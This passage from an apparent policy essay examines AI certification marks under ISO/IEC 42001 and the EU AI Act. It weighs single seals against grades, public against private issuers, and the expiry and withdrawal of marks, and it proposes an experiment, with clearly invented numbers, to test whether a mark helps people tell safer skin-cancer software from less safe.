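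ISO/IEC 42001 certificates apply to organisations. An auditor checks whether a company has a system for managing AI, with policies, risk assessments and people responsible for them. SQS, a Swiss certification body, says in *ISO/IEC 42001* that an auditor returns every year and the company must recertify after three years. In *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, SQS adds that anyone with the certificate's number can check online that it is valid. ISO (2025) has also published a standard that certifiers must meet.

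Companies can easily make an ISO 42001 certificate sound like a product test. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in 2024 that its certification covered four AI services, including Bedrock, which gives other companies access to AI models. The auditor assessed how AWS manages those services, so the certificate does not show that a model on Bedrock gives correct answers. It also does not show that a product is legal in Europe. *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certifier DQS, states that the standard does not by itself confer compliance with the AI Act.

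Know Center's seal applies to products, but accuracy is not among its seven criteria. They include data protection, human oversight, sustainability, "digital sovereignty" and economic viability, the last of which matters to a business buyer but hardly at all to the person the AI is judging. Know Center requires an assessment during the research or prototype phase, and afterwards the company commits to assessing itself.

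### Calibrated trust or discipline for makers

A mark meant to help people judge AI should produce calibrated trust, because a mark that raises trust in every product carrying it helps only if nearly all of those products are good. Pfeuffer cites survey evidence that many people wrongly presume safeguards are already in place for AI in areas such as health care and hiring. A seal backed by a weak check would strengthen that false belief.

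The main objection is that the public's reaction hardly matters, because a mark's value lies in making manufacturers improve their products. Few passengers read the certificate in a lift, but they are safer because the manufacturer had to earn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company making skin-cancer software has to pass a check, and in preparing for it cuts the share of cancers its program misses from 20 in 100 to 10. Patients benefit even if they have never heard of the mark. In the invented example in the first section, by contrast, a certificate changed what 2 people in 100 did. The AI Act also makes the manufacturer sign a declaration that its system complies and take responsibility for it, so authorities can hold the manufacturer to account.

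This is a strong argument, but it supports the assessment more than the public mark. If it doesn't matter whether the public notices, an authority can require the same assessment and file the result without putting a mark on the product. Adding the mark then helps or harms people only by changing what they believe and do.

To discipline companies, a certification scheme also needs assessors who are willing to find fault. TRUSTe's web seal imposed little discipline, and a maker that assesses its own hiring software may be no stricter. In a voluntary scheme, the discipline comes from customers, since companies pay for audits mainly when someone rewards them for it. But those customers can be hospitals or businesses that know what to ask for, and a scheme can give them a detailed report instead of a public seal.

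A certification scheme should therefore justify its checks by the improvements they require manufacturers to make, and its public badge by whether the badge helps people tell better products from worse ones.

### One seal or several grades

A single seal is quick to understand, and the issuer has to defend only one threshold. But a company that barely passes gets the same seal as the best in the field, so the seal gives it no reason to improve. Grades reward improvement above the minimum. Pfeuffer adds that a shopper cannot know whether a product without a seal failed or never applied, whereas a low grade shows that the product was assessed.

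Grades can mislead even when every figure behind them is correct. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer and colleagues showed prototype labels for two image-recognition programs to 16 people, most of whom worked with AI.

| | Graded A | Graded C |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63% | 81% |
| Correct answers on degraded images | 59% | 68% |
| Energy per image (watt-seconds) | 0.61 | 1.64 |

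The program graded A made nearly twice as many mistakes as the one graded C, but it earned the better grade because the grade also rewarded low energy use and speed. A company sorting millions of holiday photographs might well prefer the A program, but a patient would want the C program and would have to look beyond the grade to find that out. The software behind the labels lets users change how much each measure counts, but a printed grade has to use the same weights for everyone.

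A grade for "trustworthy AI" would combine even less similar things, such as privacy, fairness and accuracy, so excellent privacy could make up for poor diagnoses. The issuer could avoid this by grading only one measurable thing, such as the share of cancers missed, or by capping each product's overall grade at its accuracy grade.

### A public issuer or a private one

A public authority can demand documents and does not depend on fees from customers who could go elsewhere, and some are already familiar to most people. Private certifiers may hire specialists faster, and respondents in the rash experiment valued certification by the Mayo Clinic as much as FDA approval. People's reactions to a government agency can depend on their politics, as the experiment on federal rules for cars showed.

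A careless check misleads more people when the issuer is famous, so an authority that puts its name on a scheme should control the check, or at least publish how often applicants fail. The AI Act instead leaves most outside checks to notified bodies, and a maker that needs an outside check can generally choose which body does it, as with medical devices.

Any trust mark should name its issuer and make clear who did the checking. People discount a company's certification of itself only if they can recognise it, and the CE mark looks almost the same whoever did the assessment. Adding "Checked by the maker" would take up little more room. Makers would object that the phrase makes a legal product look suspect, and it might put some people off good software, but it would be true, and people who don't mind self-certification could ignore it.

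### Performance figures beside the seal

Patients and radiologists care more about performance than approval. Accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems in the market that Erlei and colleagues built. The AI Act already requires makers of high-risk systems to state accuracy in the instructions for use, but those instructions go to the organisation that runs the system, such as a hospital, and patients seldom see them.

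One argument against showing figures is that people may believe a misleading figure more readily than a misleading seal, as they did with the returns of FinBot, the fictional investment adviser. A maker can also choose a test that makes its product look better than it is.

A figure is more useful if somebody other than the maker measured it on people like those who will use the product, and if it comes with a comparison. "Misses 10 cancers in 100, and specialists miss 14" (again, invented numbers) is easier to act on than "misses 10 cancers in 100" alone, which alarms some readers and reassures others. No single figure would be much use for chatbots and other general-purpose AI, because their accuracy varies too much across kinds of questions.

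### Mandatory or voluntary labels

When labels are voluntary, makers of poor products either go without one or, as with TRUSTe, apply for a lax one. Compulsory labels prevent these selection problems.

But a compulsory label needs criteria that everyone can apply, and Europe's difficulty in writing standards shows how hard such criteria are to produce. A government that requires grades before anyone can measure what they stand for will mislead more people than a voluntary scheme could. Audits also cost a small company a larger share of its income. Once every product carries the same mark, it no longer helps anyone choose, much as "meets federal requirements" is of little use to car buyers.

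The AI Act makes the CE mark compulsory for high-risk systems and leaves most others without one. A missing mark may therefore mean that the system poses little risk, that the maker has broken the law, or that the maker decided its system fell outside the high-risk class. A maker who decides this about a system on the law's list of high-risk uses must still enter it in the EU database, so officials and journalists can look for doubtful decisions.

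The case for mandatory certification is strongest where the potential harm is serious and the issuer can measure performance, as with diagnostic software. Elsewhere, a voluntary scheme can reduce the selection problem by publishing the names of applicants that fail. This would deter some firms from applying, but the results for those that did apply would give the public better information.

### Expiry, withdrawal and incident reports

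A mark that never expires gradually stops describing the product. Short certificate terms solve this but cost more, and an issuer renewing thousands of certificates may do it without much thought. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors come back every year, but for systems that makers assess themselves, the AI Act requires only a one-time assessment of the maker's quality management (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*).

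Notified bodies can suspend or withdraw a certificate if a system no longer meets the requirements and the maker doesn't fix it in time. They must then inform the national authority and other notified bodies, but the same part of the law doesn't require them to tell users. Publicizing these decisions would help users and give makers a stronger reason to comply. It could also make notified bodies reluctant to withdraw certificates, since each withdrawal would become a news story. Crises in other industries suggest that this coverage might also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong.

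A public register that routinely listed every renewal, restriction and withdrawal would reduce that problem, because each withdrawal would be one entry among many. Outsiders could also count the withdrawals. If an issuer had withdrawn almost no marks in ten years, as TRUSTe had, people would have reason to ask whether it was checking compliance.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Counts of these incidents, like crash counts, mean little unless makers also publish how often people use the system. Even then, makers that look hard for errors will report more of them. An issuer that withdrew the mark because of the number of reports would penalize makers for reporting honestly, so it should withdraw the mark only when a maker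 hides incidents or fails to fix faults.

### When a certified model changes

Software makers update their products far more often than issuers can reassess them. The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Changes that the maker planned and documented do not count, even if the system keeps learning while in use.

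Like the update plans that makers can agree on with the FDA, this spares hospitals from running a version with a known fault for months while waiting for paperwork on the repaired one. But the maker will usually be the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it saves money by deciding that the change isn't. An update can also unintentionally make a program worse.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection cannot establish whether an AI system complies, because its behaviour may change or be hard to predict. They want assessors to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and to keep checking while the system is in use. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises certifiers, so they may be inclined to favour outside checks. Their argument is also the best reason to certify procedures, since a company's way of testing updates can outlast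 any particular version, although good procedures don't guarantee a good product.

An issuer could also hold a set of test cases that the maker never sees and run every new version on them. If the score fell by more than an agreed amount, the mark would lapse until someone had investigated. The test set has to be large. For a program that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 cases give a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the issuer could easily miss a one-point drop. With 10,000 cases, the margin is about 0.6 points. Running the old and new versions on the same cases would make the comparison more precise. The issuer would need fresh cases from time to time, since a maker that saw its scores often enough could tune the software to the test.

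The mark should also show which version the issuer last tested and when. Most patients would ignore these details, but hospital staff could see at once if they were running a newer version.

### Testing a mark before launch

A scheme's operator can test whether its mark improves trust calibration before putting it on any product. The experiment should show two systems that would both qualify for the mark, one clearly safer than the other, each with and without the mark.

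Take two invented programs that judge photographs of skin spots. One misses 5 cancers in 100 and the other misses 20, and the scheme certifies anything that misses fewer than 25. Researchers randomly assign people to see one program, either with no mark, with a plain seal, or with a mark that gives the number of cancers missed. Everyone tries the program on a few photographs with known answers, then rates their trust in it from 1 to 5. The results might look like this, with all numbers invented:

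| | Trust in the less safe program | Trust in the safer program | Gap | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Plain seal | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Mark with cancers missed | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

A mark should be judged by how much it changes the gap in trust between the two programs. The plain seal raised trust in both by 0.4, so the gap stayed at 0.2. The mark with figures widened the gap by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1.0. A company that measured only average trust would choose the seal.

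The researchers should also ask what people would do, because trust ratings alone cannot show whether a mark does harm. For example, they could ask whether people would skip the doctor if the program called a spot harmless. The last column below, again using invented numbers, shows how many cancers would go undetected if 1,000 people with skin cancer used each program. Each figure is the number of cancers the program misses multiplied by the share of people who would skip the doctor.

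| | Skip the doctor, less safe program | Skip the doctor, safer program | Undetected cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 30% | 34% | 60 + 17 = 77 |
| Plain seal | 42% | 46% | 84 + 23 = 107 |
| Mark with cancers missed | 20% | 50% | 40 + 25 = 65 |

In this example the seal does harm, although the scheme's operators check programs honestly and people like the result. The mark with figures reduces undetected cancers overall but slightly increases them among users of the safer program, because more of those users skip the doctor. That increase may be acceptable if many healthy people avoid a visit, and the operators should decide beforehand how to weigh undetected cancers against avoided visits.

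Detecting a change in the gap takes about twice as many people per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size. If trust ratings vary by about one point between people, which is typical of such scales, detecting a 0.2-point change in the gap would take about 800 people in each of the six groups, or 4,800 in all. Most of the experiments on AI labels had a few hundred participants.

The test would measure only the first impressions of people who had to look at the mark. Few patients would notice it in a clinic, so its benefits and harms would both be smaller there. Someone other than the issuer should run the experiment and publish the pass rule in advance, because the issuer will want to launch the mark. The harder requirement is finding two certified systems whose safety someone has measured. Most current AI marks could not easily meet this requirement, because their issuers examine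 procedures and documents and do not measure how often the systems are wrong.
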